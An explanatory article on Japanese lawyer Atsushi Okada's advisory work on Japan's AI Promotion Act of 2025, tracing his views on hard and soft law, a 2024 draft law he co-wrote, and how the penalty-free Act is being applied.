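# Atsushi Okada on AI law in Japan

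## Who is Atsushi Okada, and what part did he have in Japan's AI law?

Atsushi Okada (岡田淳) is a Japanese technology lawyer and a partner at the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. He has advised the Japanese government on AI since May 2023, as a member of expert bodies whose discussions led to the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The Act (No. 53 of 2025) is Japan's first general law on AI. It requires the government to adopt a national AI plan and contains no penalties.

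Okada graduated in law from the University of Tokyo in 2001, joined the Japanese bar in 2002 and took a master's degree at Harvard Law School in 2007. He then spent a year in Silicon Valley with the American firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. He now co-heads Mori Hamada & Matsumoto's practice groups for intellectual property, data security, fintech, healthcare and AI, according to the firm's profile of him, *Atsushi Okada*. He has also taught copyright law at Aoyama Gakuin University's business school since 2011.

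His government work on AI began in 2017, well before ChatGPT, when he joined the economy ministry's study group on AI and data contract guidelines. The group advised companies on how to write contracts over data and AI software, and he chaired one of its working groups. In 2021 he joined the ministry's working group on AI governance guidelines. In 2023 he joined the ministry's working group on guidelines for AI businesses, a Tokyo Metropolitan Government committee on text-generating AI, and a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team. Much of this work went into guidelines that are not legally binding, and he had spent years on them by the time Japan began to consider an AI statute.

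### Hard law, soft law and Japan's habit of guidelines

Hard law means legally binding rules, such as statutes and regulations. Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes that influence conduct but are not legally binding. A statute is hard law even if it carries no penalties, which is easy to overlook in arguments about Japan.

The government's advisers, the AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group, compared laws that carry penalties with guidelines in their Interim Report of February 2025 (*中間とりまとめ*), on which officials based the bill. They wrote that penalties let the authorities compel compliance, but that lawmakers need time to define exactly what they are forbidding, and the rules may hold back the field. Guidelines can adapt quickly to the technology and do less harm to innovation, but they may depend on companies' willingness to comply. The advisers also made a case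 for statutes without penalties, arguing that merely writing a duty into law puts some discipline on companies, including foreign ones.

Before 2024 Japan had relied on guidelines and existing laws, with each ministry handling its own field. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission warned businesses and public bodies about handling personal data when they use generative AI. In March 2024 a subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained how existing copyright law applies to AI. A month later the internal affairs and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which the 2023 working group had worked on. The Council and Study Group acknowledged that no one in government had been examining a statute specific to AI. They also cited an international survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought current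 rules were enough for using AI safely, the lowest share among 17 countries.

### The advisory bodies

The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) first met on 11 May 2023. It had eight members, including its chair, Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. Okada was the only practising lawyer. The other six were three academics (Arisa Ema, Yoshihiro Kawahara and Shinichi Yamaguchi) and three executives (Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, which works with authors and artists).

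The Council could advise but had no power to make rules. It sat beneath a council of all cabinet ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, as a chart in the internal affairs ministry's *新たなＡＩの検討体制* shows. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida wanted the Council's work to feed into the government's innovation strategy, its annual economic policy and international rule-making.

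In July 2024 the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) under the Council to examine whether Japan needed an AI law. Matsuo chaired this group too. Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, was his deputy, and the other twelve members came from universities, industry associations, companies, law firms and a consumer organisation. The group could propose legislation, but the cabinet and then the Diet, Japan's parliament, would have to take it up.

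Atsushi Okada was not a member of the study group but attended as a member of its parent Council. The Okada on the group's roster is Ryutaro Okada, executive director of the Japan Deep Learning Association. Atsushi Okada attended meetings that many of his Council colleagues missed. The attendance list for the hearing of 10 September 2024, in the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), includes only four Council members: Matsuo, Ema, Sadoshima and Okada.

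The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister. In September 2025 the Headquarters set up the AI Strategy Expert Panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会) to examine specialist questions. The Cabinet Office's draft of that decision, *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025), gives the panel three main subjects: the government's AI guideline, its research into AI, and the AI Basic Plan, the national plan that the Act requires. The prime minister appoints the panel's members, who again advise the ministers but don't make the decisions.

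The Cabinet Office's roster for the panel, *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, lists sixteen members: all eight members of the old Council, five more people from the Study Group and three newcomers. One newcomer is Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA. Atsushi Okada attended the first meeting on 19 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), and the next three. He is not on the attendance list for 26 June 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026). Yosuke Okada is, so searching that list by surname alone could lead to confusion between the two.

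### How the advisers made the Interim Report

Kishida gave the Study Group four principles at its opening session on 2 August 2024. It was to pursue innovation and protection from risk together, design rules that could keep up with the technology, keep them compatible with other countries' rules, and make sure the government itself bought and used AI properly. The group then heard fifteen speakers over three sessions in August and September. Google, Microsoft and Meta appeared, as did Japanese companies, the city of Kobe, academics and a practising lawyer.

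Businesses mostly asked for restraint. On 10 September a lawyer for ABEJA said that nobody can assess an AI system's risk apart from its use, and that sector-specific rules, existing statutes and soft law would together be enough. The AI developer Preferred Networks wanted new law only where the market failed to drive out unethical products. A speaker on international standards worried that Japan had no link between its laws and its standards similar to the European Union's, where standards bodies turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Several members found the businesses' case persuasive. Others replied that important matters sometimes need hard law, and one member said the group had not yet considered the general public's perspective.

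The draft was ready on 26 December. The Study Group discussed it for an hour that morning, then met jointly with the Council for half an hour at the prime minister's office, where they approved it for public comment without objection. Before the public had seen the draft, Shigeru Ishiba, by then prime minister, told ministers at the same meeting to prepare a bill for early submission to the Diet, as the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) shows.

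Over the next four weeks 4,557 comments arrived, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, according to the secretariat's summary, the Council and Study Group's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Many individuals called guidelines and existing law inadequate and asked for penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data and measures against deepfakes. Some also objected that the hearings had left out the people whose work AI companies use for training. Organisations worried more about heavy-handed investigations, certification schemes and rules inconsistent with those of other countries. Individuals sent 975 comments on the section on law and soft law, more than on any other section.

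The secretariat then made several additions, including examples of what a government guideline might contain, but told the members that the substance had not changed. The two bodies met jointly for another half hour on 4 February 2025, in the seventh and last meeting on the Study Group's list. Matsuo asked whether everyone approved, and no one objected, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

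The advisers could shape the bill's direction, but civil servants were already writing its clauses before the Interim Report was final. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), dated January, explains a draft article by article to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills.

### What the Interim Report recommended

The Council and Study Group matched fourteen risks, from leaked trade secrets to faulty self-driving cars, with relevant existing statutes. The only risk for which they found none was loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a human level. They concluded that ministries should first deal with AI through the laws and guidelines of their own fields, and that the state should add legal regulation only where it cannot expect companies to act voluntarily.

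The advisers' reasoning was partly cultural. They wrote that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule may make them hold back more than it requires. In the consultation, the electronics industry association JEITA objected to basing policy on this, because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use. The objection is fair, and it is in tension with the advisers' own insistence that any new system should cover foreign companies on equal terms.

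The advisers did want a statute, though, for three purposes. It should establish a central policy body with authority to draw up a national strategy and ask ministries for cooperation. It should provide for a government guideline in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. And it should let officials survey how companies develop and use AI, look into the causes of serious incidents, give guidance or advice, and inform the public. The advisers thought the third function needed a legal basis because it would fail without cooperation from companies in Japan and abroad. They also warned the government against using it arbitrarily and asked it to respect trade secrets.

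Other jurisdictions apply stricter rules to AI models based on the computing power used to train them or their number of users. The Council and Study Group doubted that size was a reliable guide, since smaller models were starting to perform well, but they did not propose another threshold. According to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for science and technology policy, told the Council in June 2025 that the government had built its bill on the Interim Report.

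### What the minutes can prove about Okada

The official minutes of the Council and Study Group meetings list members' remarks without names, so nobody can trace any of these recommendations to Okada from them. The minutes show that he attended and that he joined in approving the whole text on 4 February 2025, but not how much he influenced any part of it.

The first Council meeting is the only one where a reader can make a decent guess at which remarks were Okada's. The Cabinet Office noted that members gave their opinions in turn, and the remarks seem to follow the order of the roster. Ema is listed first, and the remarks open with ethics and public participation. Okada is listed second, and the next remarks are about whether Japan should regulate AI through hard law. Later, one speaker mentions attending a conference in San Francisco and another recalls taking a company public eighteen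 years earlier, which would fit Kitano and Tanaka, in the order they are listed. The passage on hard law also agrees with a paper Okada submitted under his own name that month. This is good circumstantial evidence, but attributing the passage to him is still an inference.

The minutes of later meetings give fewer clues about which remarks were Okada's. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records a member saying on the morning of 26 December 2024 that the line between hard and soft law was blurring and that Japan now revised its copyright and data protection statutes almost every year. This sounds like Okada, who practises in both fields, but it sounds just as much like Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on the Study Group, or Keiji Tonomura or Shinnosuke Fukuoka, the practising lawyers on it. Another member argued against penalties as a first step because everyone would become absorbed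 in the fine detail of the duties. Almost any member could have said this.

Ideas are as hard to trace as remarks. Closing the joint session later that morning, Matsuo said he had been struck that the proposal went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law. Okada had made a similar argument in his May 2023 paper, but the idea was widely shared by the time of the session. Another member had just told the same session that the old contrast between a hard-law Europe and a soft-law America was out of date.

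Okada may also have had influence through the AI Governance Association, an industry body he has advised since 2023. In its comments on the draft, the association said a phrase about "laws without regulation" was unclear and suggested "laws without sanctions". The final text has "laws without penalties". Neither the firm's profile nor the secretariat's summary connects Okada with that submission.

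The Expert Panel's minutes are better evidence because they record who said what. The panel meets in private, but under its rules, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会運営規則* (2025), the chair has attendees confirm the minutes. Okada's contributions are therefore recorded under his name from September 2025, after the Act had become law.

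## Does Okada prefer guidelines to binding law?

Okada has no general preference for either. In a paper for the AI Strategy Council's second meeting on 26 May 2023, which the Cabinet Office published under his name, he called it unproductive to argue over hard law and soft law as if Japan had to pick one. He wanted the government to look at each risk and combine the two as needed. He expects it to check whether existing law falls short before writing new rules, and on several points his views are close to what AI companies ask for. But in February 2024 he also co-wrote a draft of a binding law for developers of the most powerful models.

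### What is new about AI?

Okada wrote that many worries about generative AI continue debates that began before it. He wanted the government to identify the problems specific to AI, or to generative AI, and check whether existing statutes, guidelines and institutions could handle them. It should consider something new only where they could not. He opposed unnecessary regulation and government surveillance, but accepted regulation where it was really needed.

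He took the same approach in December 2025, when the AI Strategy Expert Panel discussed deepfakes. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he asked the government to set out what current law can and cannot deal with, decide whether and how far Japan needs more, and tell the public. Work on sexual deepfakes of minors was already under way, and he wanted a national policy on other kinds too.

In the 2023 paper, Okada said that binding law can protect people's rights and make business more predictable, so he wanted to keep it as an option. He also said that it can hold back innovation and become outdated, whereas the government can simply revise a guideline. The later Interim Report described similar weaknesses.

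Japan has since revised its guidelines repeatedly, which supports Okada's view of them. The ministries updated the AI Guidelines for Business in November 2024, seven months after publishing them, and again in March 2025 (Yoshinaga, *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, 2025). Version 1.2 followed in March 2026 (One Asia Lawyers, *日本の AI 法制*, 2026). But statutes can also be made quickly. The AI Promotion Act took full effect thirteen months after the Study Group first met, although it leaves most of the detail to a plan and a guideline.

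One unattributed series of remarks in the minutes of the second meeting, held in May 2023, follows Okada's paper almost point by point (Cabinet Office, *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). The speaker says they had already criticised the choice between hard and soft law at the previous meeting, which makes it considerably more likely that the passage on hard law in the first meeting's minutes is also Okada's.

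### Seven questions for any new rule

Okada wrote that if the government does regulate, it should consider seven questions. He gave each about a line and did not apply them to a case. The list below applies them to a duty to label AI-made content, but that analysis is not his.

1. Does existing law cover the problem, or does Japan need a special AI law? Laws on fraud and defamation already reach some deceptive fakes, whatever tool the maker used. A duty to label harmless content as well would need a new legal basis.
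2. What counts as high-risk AI? If stricter rules are to apply to more dangerous uses, someone has to define those uses. A realistic video of a candidate just before an election is a better target than the background of a cartoon.
3. Who bears the duty? Developers build models, providers offer services based on them, and users put them to work. A developer can build in a hidden watermark and a provider can display a notice, but a user may be able to remove both.
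4. How should the law combine detailed rules with broad principles? A rule prescribes conduct, while a principle states an aim and leaves companies to choose the means. A statute could forbid misleading viewers about whether a scene is real, and guidelines could describe suitable marks.
5. How can the law encourage companies to govern themselves? Okada wanted mechanisms that do more than order or ban particular acts. Large providers could publish how they label content and how often the labels survive copying, so that customers can compare them.
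6. Does the rule fit international rules and standards? A mark used only in Japan would burden exporters and miss most content from abroad.
7. Can the authorities enforce it? For Okada this includes whether the law applies to foreign companies and how Japan would act against them. Officials would have to detect unlabelled content, and they could do little about someone abroad running a downloaded model on a home computer.

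By this reasoning, a duty that applies only to large providers and only to realistic images, sound and video is much easier to defend than a duty on everyone.

Okada returned to the division of roles in November 2025, when the panel discussed a draft of the government guideline that the Act requires. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he complained that the draft focused too much on developers and did not make clear what developers, providers and users should each pay attention to. He said transparency and safety matter for providers and users too. He also wanted the draft to use the same terms as existing guidelines, or the government to explain why they differed.

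### His doubts about transparency and labels

Okada used transparency to illustrate why he disliked abstract debate about AI rules. He wanted policymakers to understand the technology and how businesses behave, and to ask what a rule would achieve. It was hard to say how much transparency to require and for which uses. Making companies disclose their algorithms was generally difficult because of trade secrets and the risk of misuse.

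He also doubted that the authorities could enforce a duty to mark content as "made with AI". Such content is hard to detect, so a duty might just lead people to hide it. And as people mix AI-made material with other work, it may become impossible to separate or trace. At the same meeting, another member argued similarly against strong regulation in general, saying that people would keep using AI where problems are harder to see.

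The speaker whose remarks match Okada's paper also discussed a possible compromise, Japan's law on digital platforms, which makes a limited number of companies disclose the main factors behind their rankings. This is a form of co-regulation, in which the state sets a duty and companies work out how to meet it. The speaker thought the law was a useful reference, but questioned how much a list of main factors would reveal about an AI system.

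These objections are strong against a duty on everyone who publishes AI-made content, but weaker against duties on a few large developers, whom the authorities can at least identify.

### The 2024 draft law

Okada helped to propose duties of that kind in February 2024. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) outlined a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". Its five authors were Keiji Tonomura, Okada, two other lawyers and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, all volunteers from a working group of the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team. In *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), the law firm Atsumi & Sakai called it a private proposal by members of the team.

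Under the draft, the state would designate certain developers of foundation models, the general models on which many AI services run, according to the models' size and purpose. Those developers would have seven duties:

- to test models in especially risky areas, using outside testers as well as their own;
- to share information about risks with the government and other companies;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training;
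- to have third parties look for and report flaws;
- to adopt ways of telling users that they are dealing with generative AI;
- to publish what their models can and cannot do;
- to support research on risks to society.

These came from eight voluntary commitments that AI companies had made in the United States. The draft left out one, on using AI to solve social problems. Companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute, and officials could inspect them after a breach or an incident. The draft also provided for surcharges and criminal penalties.

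Tonomura and colleagues gave two scenarios to show why Japan might need such a law. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American model. The developer gives detailed information to European and American authorities, which have legal powers over it, but Japan receives less information, and receives it later.

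The draft answers some of Okada's seven questions. It proposes a special law, puts the duties on developers and combines broad statutory duties with detailed industry codes. It leaves open how to measure a model's size and purpose, and whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. Okada had doubted that Japan could enforce labelling in general, but the draft's duty to tell users about generative AI doesn't necessarily conflict with that view, because it would apply only to a few designated companies. The draft has five authors, and nobody can tell which parts were his. Still, he was willing to put his name to binding duties for leading developers, so he probably didn't oppose hard law in principle.

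Two months later, the project team's own white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), recommended a much looser approach based on voluntary action, with soft law and the minimum necessary hard law. In his recorded remarks at the Expert Panel's first four meetings, Okada does not return to the draft's binding duties for developers. Ikegai, by contrast, asked the panel in September 2025 for a concrete code of conduct for developers of certain foundation models.

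### Slow laws and faster deregulation

At that September meeting, Okada said that law tends to lag behind new technology, especially AI, but that this is not necessarily bad. He said the important thing is to distinguish matters that suit legislation from those that do not, though the Cabinet Office's minutes do not list which are which. According to the minutes, he also said that Japan has tried to combine law with technical measures and contracts, and should continue to do so.

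Yosuke Okada of ABEJA told the same meeting that legal reforms and guidelines may not arrive in time, so companies should build their own governance.

Atsushi Okada does want changes to existing rules that hinder AI. In his 2023 paper, he called for faster and more usable deregulation procedures, so that such rules would not deter companies from new ventures. In September 2025 he said the government should also review sector laws in medicine, finance and automated driving to help bring AI into use. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the same panel, later gave the example of the Road Traffic Act, which he said makes it practically impossible for humanoid robots to walk on public roads, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of April 2026.

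The government was working on the procedures by June 2026. In a draft, the Cabinet Office proposed quicker trials in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new technology under special arrangements. It also proposed setting deadlines in advance for reviewing rules, to match the pace of technology. In an opinion, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues, 2026), seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council wanted reform to include new or stricter rules where the risks call for them. They called this modernising regulation rather than simply loosening it. Okada did not sign the opinion, but in his paper he had also asked for both deregulation and regulation where necessary.

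### Are existing law and guidelines enough?

Several companies told the Study Group at its hearing on 10 September 2024 that existing laws were sufficient. ABEJA's lawyer said that Japan looks unregulated only because nobody has spelled out that existing statutes apply to AI. Preferred Networks said it knew of no concrete case that existing law failed to cover. It also opposed starting with strict rules and relaxing them later, arguing that a country that fell behind in AI would never catch up.

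Like these witnesses, Okada starts from existing law and is wary of disclosure for its own sake. ABEJA's lawyer thought it meaningless for companies to disclose safety tests until they used a common method. Yamato Transport, a delivery company, agreed with Okada's later point about sector laws, saying that transport businesses could not yet use AI freely and that the rules governing them needed rebuilding.

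But the companies said little about the benefits Okada sees in binding law. Some Study Group members raised them, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. One suggested that legislation could protect companies as well as restrict them, and another participant noted that clear standards can make it easier to do business with confidence.

The sharpest disagreement was over foreign developers. Preferred Networks argued that they would not give Japan information bearing on national security even if a statute required it. The 2024 draft rested on the opposite assumption, that Japan would get less information without a statute. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) contains a little evidence on this. One participant, who had explained the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies, said they lost interest when they heard there was no penalty. The same person said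 that the major companies complied anyway, but that legal power to make developers provide information would still be valuable.

Yoshinaga argues that guidelines work in Japan because companies fear for their reputations, expect stricter rules if they ignore guidance, and often help write the guidance. These pressures are probably weaker for a foreign developer with little business in Japan. Yoshinaga also accepts that the government may need stronger rules if voluntary compliance fails.

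Others at the August 2024 meeting wanted firmer rules from the start. One participant worried about employers using AI to assess job applicants, and argued that its inaccuracy and opacity create problems that data protection law does not cover. Okada's approach could accommodate a rule on this, since the harm is identifiable and the participant claimed a gap in the law. It is less helpful with dangers that nobody can yet describe, because it may not be possible to identify a gap until the harm has happened.

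In the members-only discussion after the meeting, an unnamed participant said Japan should keep the strengths of its soft law but consider a flexible legal foundation for emergencies and for monitoring foreign companies. The participant added that even a "small start" would do if it kept the law from coming too late. Matsuo had read out a very similar view earlier, which he attributed to members of the AI Strategy Council.

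The proposal fits both Okada's paper and the 2024 draft, but no document names him as its author. The Cabinet Office published papers from four members for the meeting, Ryutaro Okada, Akiko Murakami, Fumiko Kudo and Susumu Hirano, and none of these papers proposes a small start.

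## How does Okada judge an AI law without penalties?

Okada probably thinks the lack of penalties in the AI Promotion Act can help the government. On 2 June 2025, five days after the Diet passed the Act, a member of the AI Strategy Council argued that officials may investigate unclear cases sooner if they have no sanctions to impose. The minutes do not name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Okada. In April 2026, in minutes that do name him, he asked the government to use the Act's investigative power quickly and flexibly. This does not mean he opposes penalties in general, since the draft law he co-wrote in 2024 included them.

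### What the Act contains

The upper house passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Part of it took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters followed on 1 September, according to One Asia Lawyers. The government's one-page summary gives two reasons for the law: Japan was slow to develop and use AI, and many people were anxious about it.

Most of the law's 28 articles set out tasks for the government. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), Articles 11 to 17 cover matters such as research, shared computing facilities, training and international cooperation. Article 18 requires the AI Basic Plan, which the Headquarters drafts and the cabinet adopts. Articles 19 to 28 set up the Headquarters, which can request documents and explanations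 from ministries and local governments and, where particularly necessary, ask anyone else to cooperate.

Article 7 is the main provision for companies. It applies to anyone who develops AI products, provides AI services or uses AI in business, so it covers a bank with a chatbot as well as the chatbot's developer. These businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Research institutes and citizens only have to try to cooperate. The government told the Diet that the businesses' duty was to make best efforts and that nobody could enforce it, although the wording suggests a firmer duty. Susumu Hirano, a law professor who sat on the AI Institutional Study Group, describes this exchange in Science Portal's interview *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026).

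Article 13 requires the government to issue a guideline in line with international norms. Prime Minister Ishiba told the Council in June 2025 that developers and users should comply with it, but no article directly requires them to. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) interprets the duty to cooperate to include following guidelines and taking part in government surveys, with no penalty for refusing.

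Under Article 16, officials are to collect information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and consider what to do. They can then give companies guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures". The article mentions no power to enter premises, demand documents or order a product off the market.

Suppose a company sells an app that imitates voice actors without their permission. Officials could ask the company how it trained the app, study the harm and advise changes to the app. They could not fine the company under the Act for refusing to answer, but if it had broken another statute, the ministry in charge of that statute could use its own powers.

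A final clause requires the government to review how the Act is working and make any changes needed, but sets no deadline. Both houses of the Diet also adopted a non-binding resolution urging stronger measures against deepfakes, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes.

### The argument of June 2025

People usually defend the lack of penalties as good for innovation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the Act deliberately avoids strict rules and penalties that could stifle development. But in an Asahi Shimbun interview that his firm lists as *Is it true that AI regulations stifle technological innovation?* (2025), business lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe questioned whether regulation holds back innovation.

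The speaker at the Council gave a different reason, based on how regulators behave. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the speaker acknowledged that the Act gives officials few means of enforcing it and that opinions differ on this. But the speaker said that when new technology raises questions without clear answers, authorities have sometimes become more cautious about strong enforcement, even with penalties available. Under a looser law, the speaker said, officials and companies need not be so timid and can raise problems early, and officials can find out the facts.

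Okada thought this would help most with problems that a single ministry struggles to handle. Some cut across several fields of law, some fall in a grey area of current law, and some the authorities have mostly left to private lawsuits. Okada wanted the Headquarters to take these on.

The minutes give no examples, but *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (Tanaka, Wachi et al., 2025), a guide by four of Okada's colleagues at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, describes several problems that fit. In one, a union at IBM Japan wanted to know how the company used its Watson AI system in setting pay. Japan has no specific rules on this, although labour and data protection law both apply. The union took the case to a labour commission, and in August 2024 the company agreed to disclose which factors the AI considered. Workers without a union would find it much harder to get this information.

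Private lawsuits are difficult too. Tanaka and colleagues explain that someone harmed by AI generally has to prove negligence, which is likely to be very hard because outsiders cannot easily reconstruct how a system reached its decision. Product liability law covers AI software only if it is built into a physical object. Even without a fine, an official inquiry could be valuable because it could establish facts that victims cannot.

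The claim that regulators hold back also has some support. When the Personal Information Protection Commission issued its warnings on generative AI in June 2023, it responded to OpenAI's handling of sensitive data with a warning too, although it enforces a statute with penalties. This shows that regulators don't always use the penalties available to them, though a warning may have been the right response to a new technology rather than a sign of timidity.

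### Was the speaker Okada?

The five members at the meeting were Matsuo (the chair), Okada, Yoshihiro Kawahara, Yohei Sadoshima and Shinichi Yamaguchi. The minutes contain five sets of remarks, and their subjects fit the attendance list in order, with the chair last. The first is about law, and Okada was the only lawyer among the members. The second is about the pace of AI research, which suits Kawahara, an engineering professor. The third is about manga and anime, which suits Sadoshima, whose company works with authors and artists. The fourth is about disinformation, which Yamaguchi raised again under his own name in April 2026. The fifth sounds like a chair's overview.

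The first speaker also discussed reform of data protection law, one of Okada's fields. Together, these details make the attribution much more reliable than the one for the Council's first meeting in 2023, though it is still an inference.

The nearest thing to confirmation under his own name comes from the AI Strategy Expert Panel's meeting of 9 April 2026. The Cabinet Office's minutes record Okada saying that the government should keep reviewing the Act while making the fullest possible use of it. He wanted officials to work within the current Act and use its investigative power flexibly to make enforcement against malicious infringements of rights more effective.

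These remarks support the June speaker's practical conclusion that the government should use the Act actively despite its lack of penalties. The more unusual claim, that officials may be bolder without penalties, appears only in the unsigned remarks.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates companies directly. Hirano describes its four classes of AI: the EU bans systems with unacceptable risk, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Japan's Act has no risk classes. The law firm White & Case (2026), in *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, contrasts the EU's wide duties and heavy fines with a Japanese law largely limited to a national plan and basic policies. The firm sees no major change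 from Japan's earlier reliance on guidelines.

The June speaker thought Europe was showing signs of retreating from excessive regulation, and that the United States was in some confusion because of a change of government and diverging federal and state policies. The speaker thought Japan had been consistent and praised its flexible framework.

Events since then partly support this view of Europe. The EU has delayed some of its law and tightened other parts. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those companies use in hiring or lending, were due in August 2026, but on 7 May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027. Hirose (2026), in *欧州ビジネス法務通信 2026 年 6 月号*, reports that the same deal set 2 December 2026 as the start of duties to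 label AI-generated content. The deal also added a ban on generating non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

Okada's own view of the EU Act is poorly documented. His firm lists an article entitled "EU AI Act" among his publications. It belongs to a series on technology and copyright that opened in April 2024 with *Basic Act on Promotion of Responsible AI (Tentative Name)* (2024), on the draft law he had co-written. The EU article's title doesn't indicate whether he approves of the Act, so the evidence for his view of Europe is mainly a sentence or two in the unsigned remarks.

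The same speaker asked the Japanese government to keep collecting lessons from foreign enforcement and lawsuits involving OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, which could serve as models or as warnings.

The case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, offers more recent lessons. Britain's data protection regulator announced an investigation into it in February 2026. Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal sexual images, prevent them and remove them (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2026). Under Article 16, Japanese officials could only ask a company for the same information.

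### Will companies cooperate?

One objection is that companies can ignore a duty that nobody enforces. Hirano reports that members of the Diet criticised the duty to cooperate as too weak, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the lack of penalties among the Act's gaps. Ikegai, Okada's co-author on the 2024 draft, told the Expert Panel in April 2026 that Article 16 relies on voluntary cooperation and that the government will have to find ways to make its guidance effective as AI becomes part of society's infrastructure. In November 2025, he had asked the government to monitor whether companies follow the guideline, with progress reports from providers of influential models.

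Hirano himself mostly defends the Act. He calls it "semi-hard law", between a statute with sanctions and a guideline. He mainly argues that lawmakers need evidence of a problem before they can define an offence, and many AI risks have not yet materialised. If officials first enforce existing law properly, they will find out where it falls short. He compares the Act to Japan's equal employment law, which began without strong regulation and became stricter as society changed.

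This is close to Okada's own approach of looking for gaps before writing new rules. But it depends on officials learning about the gaps, and companies hold much of the information. Hirano gives the example of his students who were rejected after AI job interviews and had no idea why. Without an explanation, they could not tell whether the employer had broken any law.

He also describes an American company that stopped offering AI assessments of interviews after a civil rights group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. This suggests that raising a problem publicly can be enough to change what a company does. However, the commission has enforcement powers, so the company may have acted partly because it feared enforcement.

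Some panel members preferred rewards to sanctions. Arisa Ema suggested in November 2025 that investors could favour companies with good AI governance, as they do with environmental and social standards, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC wanted companies to get credit for volunteering information about good practice as well as reports on accidents. Such incentives, like the reputational pressure behind Japan's guidelines, would have little effect on an anonymous app maker abroad, and that kind of company is also the most likely to ignore a letter from the Cabinet Office.

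Officials could ask companies fewer questions if they made better use of existing reports. At the June 2025 meeting, the internal affairs ministry proposed that officials draw on reports companies already make under the Hiroshima AI Process. That would save companies work and keep Japan's questions in line with other countries', but it would only help with companies that choose to report.

### Okada on the guideline and the Basic Plan

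On 4 November 2025, the panel discussed outlines of the guideline and the first AI Basic Plan. Some members wanted numerical targets in the plan. Masaya Mori, for example, suggested making 90% of working documents readable by AI within two years. Okada saw some use in targets but warned that they can become ends in themselves. He said officials may put resources into what they can measure and neglect important things they can't, and that in AI a figure may soon be out of date. He wanted the government to check and revise any targets it set. Whether or not it used numbers, he said, it should make clear who was responsible for each task and when it was due.

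That last request matters because the Act mostly gives duties to the government, so deadlines and named ministries are among the few ways to tell whether anyone is carrying it out.

Okada criticized how the guideline was drafted. He questioned whether it should present returns to intellectual property holders as the only pillar of innovation, and whether fairness and safety belonged under one heading. He also found its definitions of transparency and accountability vague. Small differences in wording and structure can cause trouble for a company trying to follow several government documents at once.

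The Headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet adopted the plan four days later. By April 2026 the panel was already discussing a revision. Okada asked for more active use of the Act. He also wanted the government to investigate important issues raised in its public consultation on rules affecting the use of AI, and to plan AI and energy policy together, including the power supply and location of data centres.

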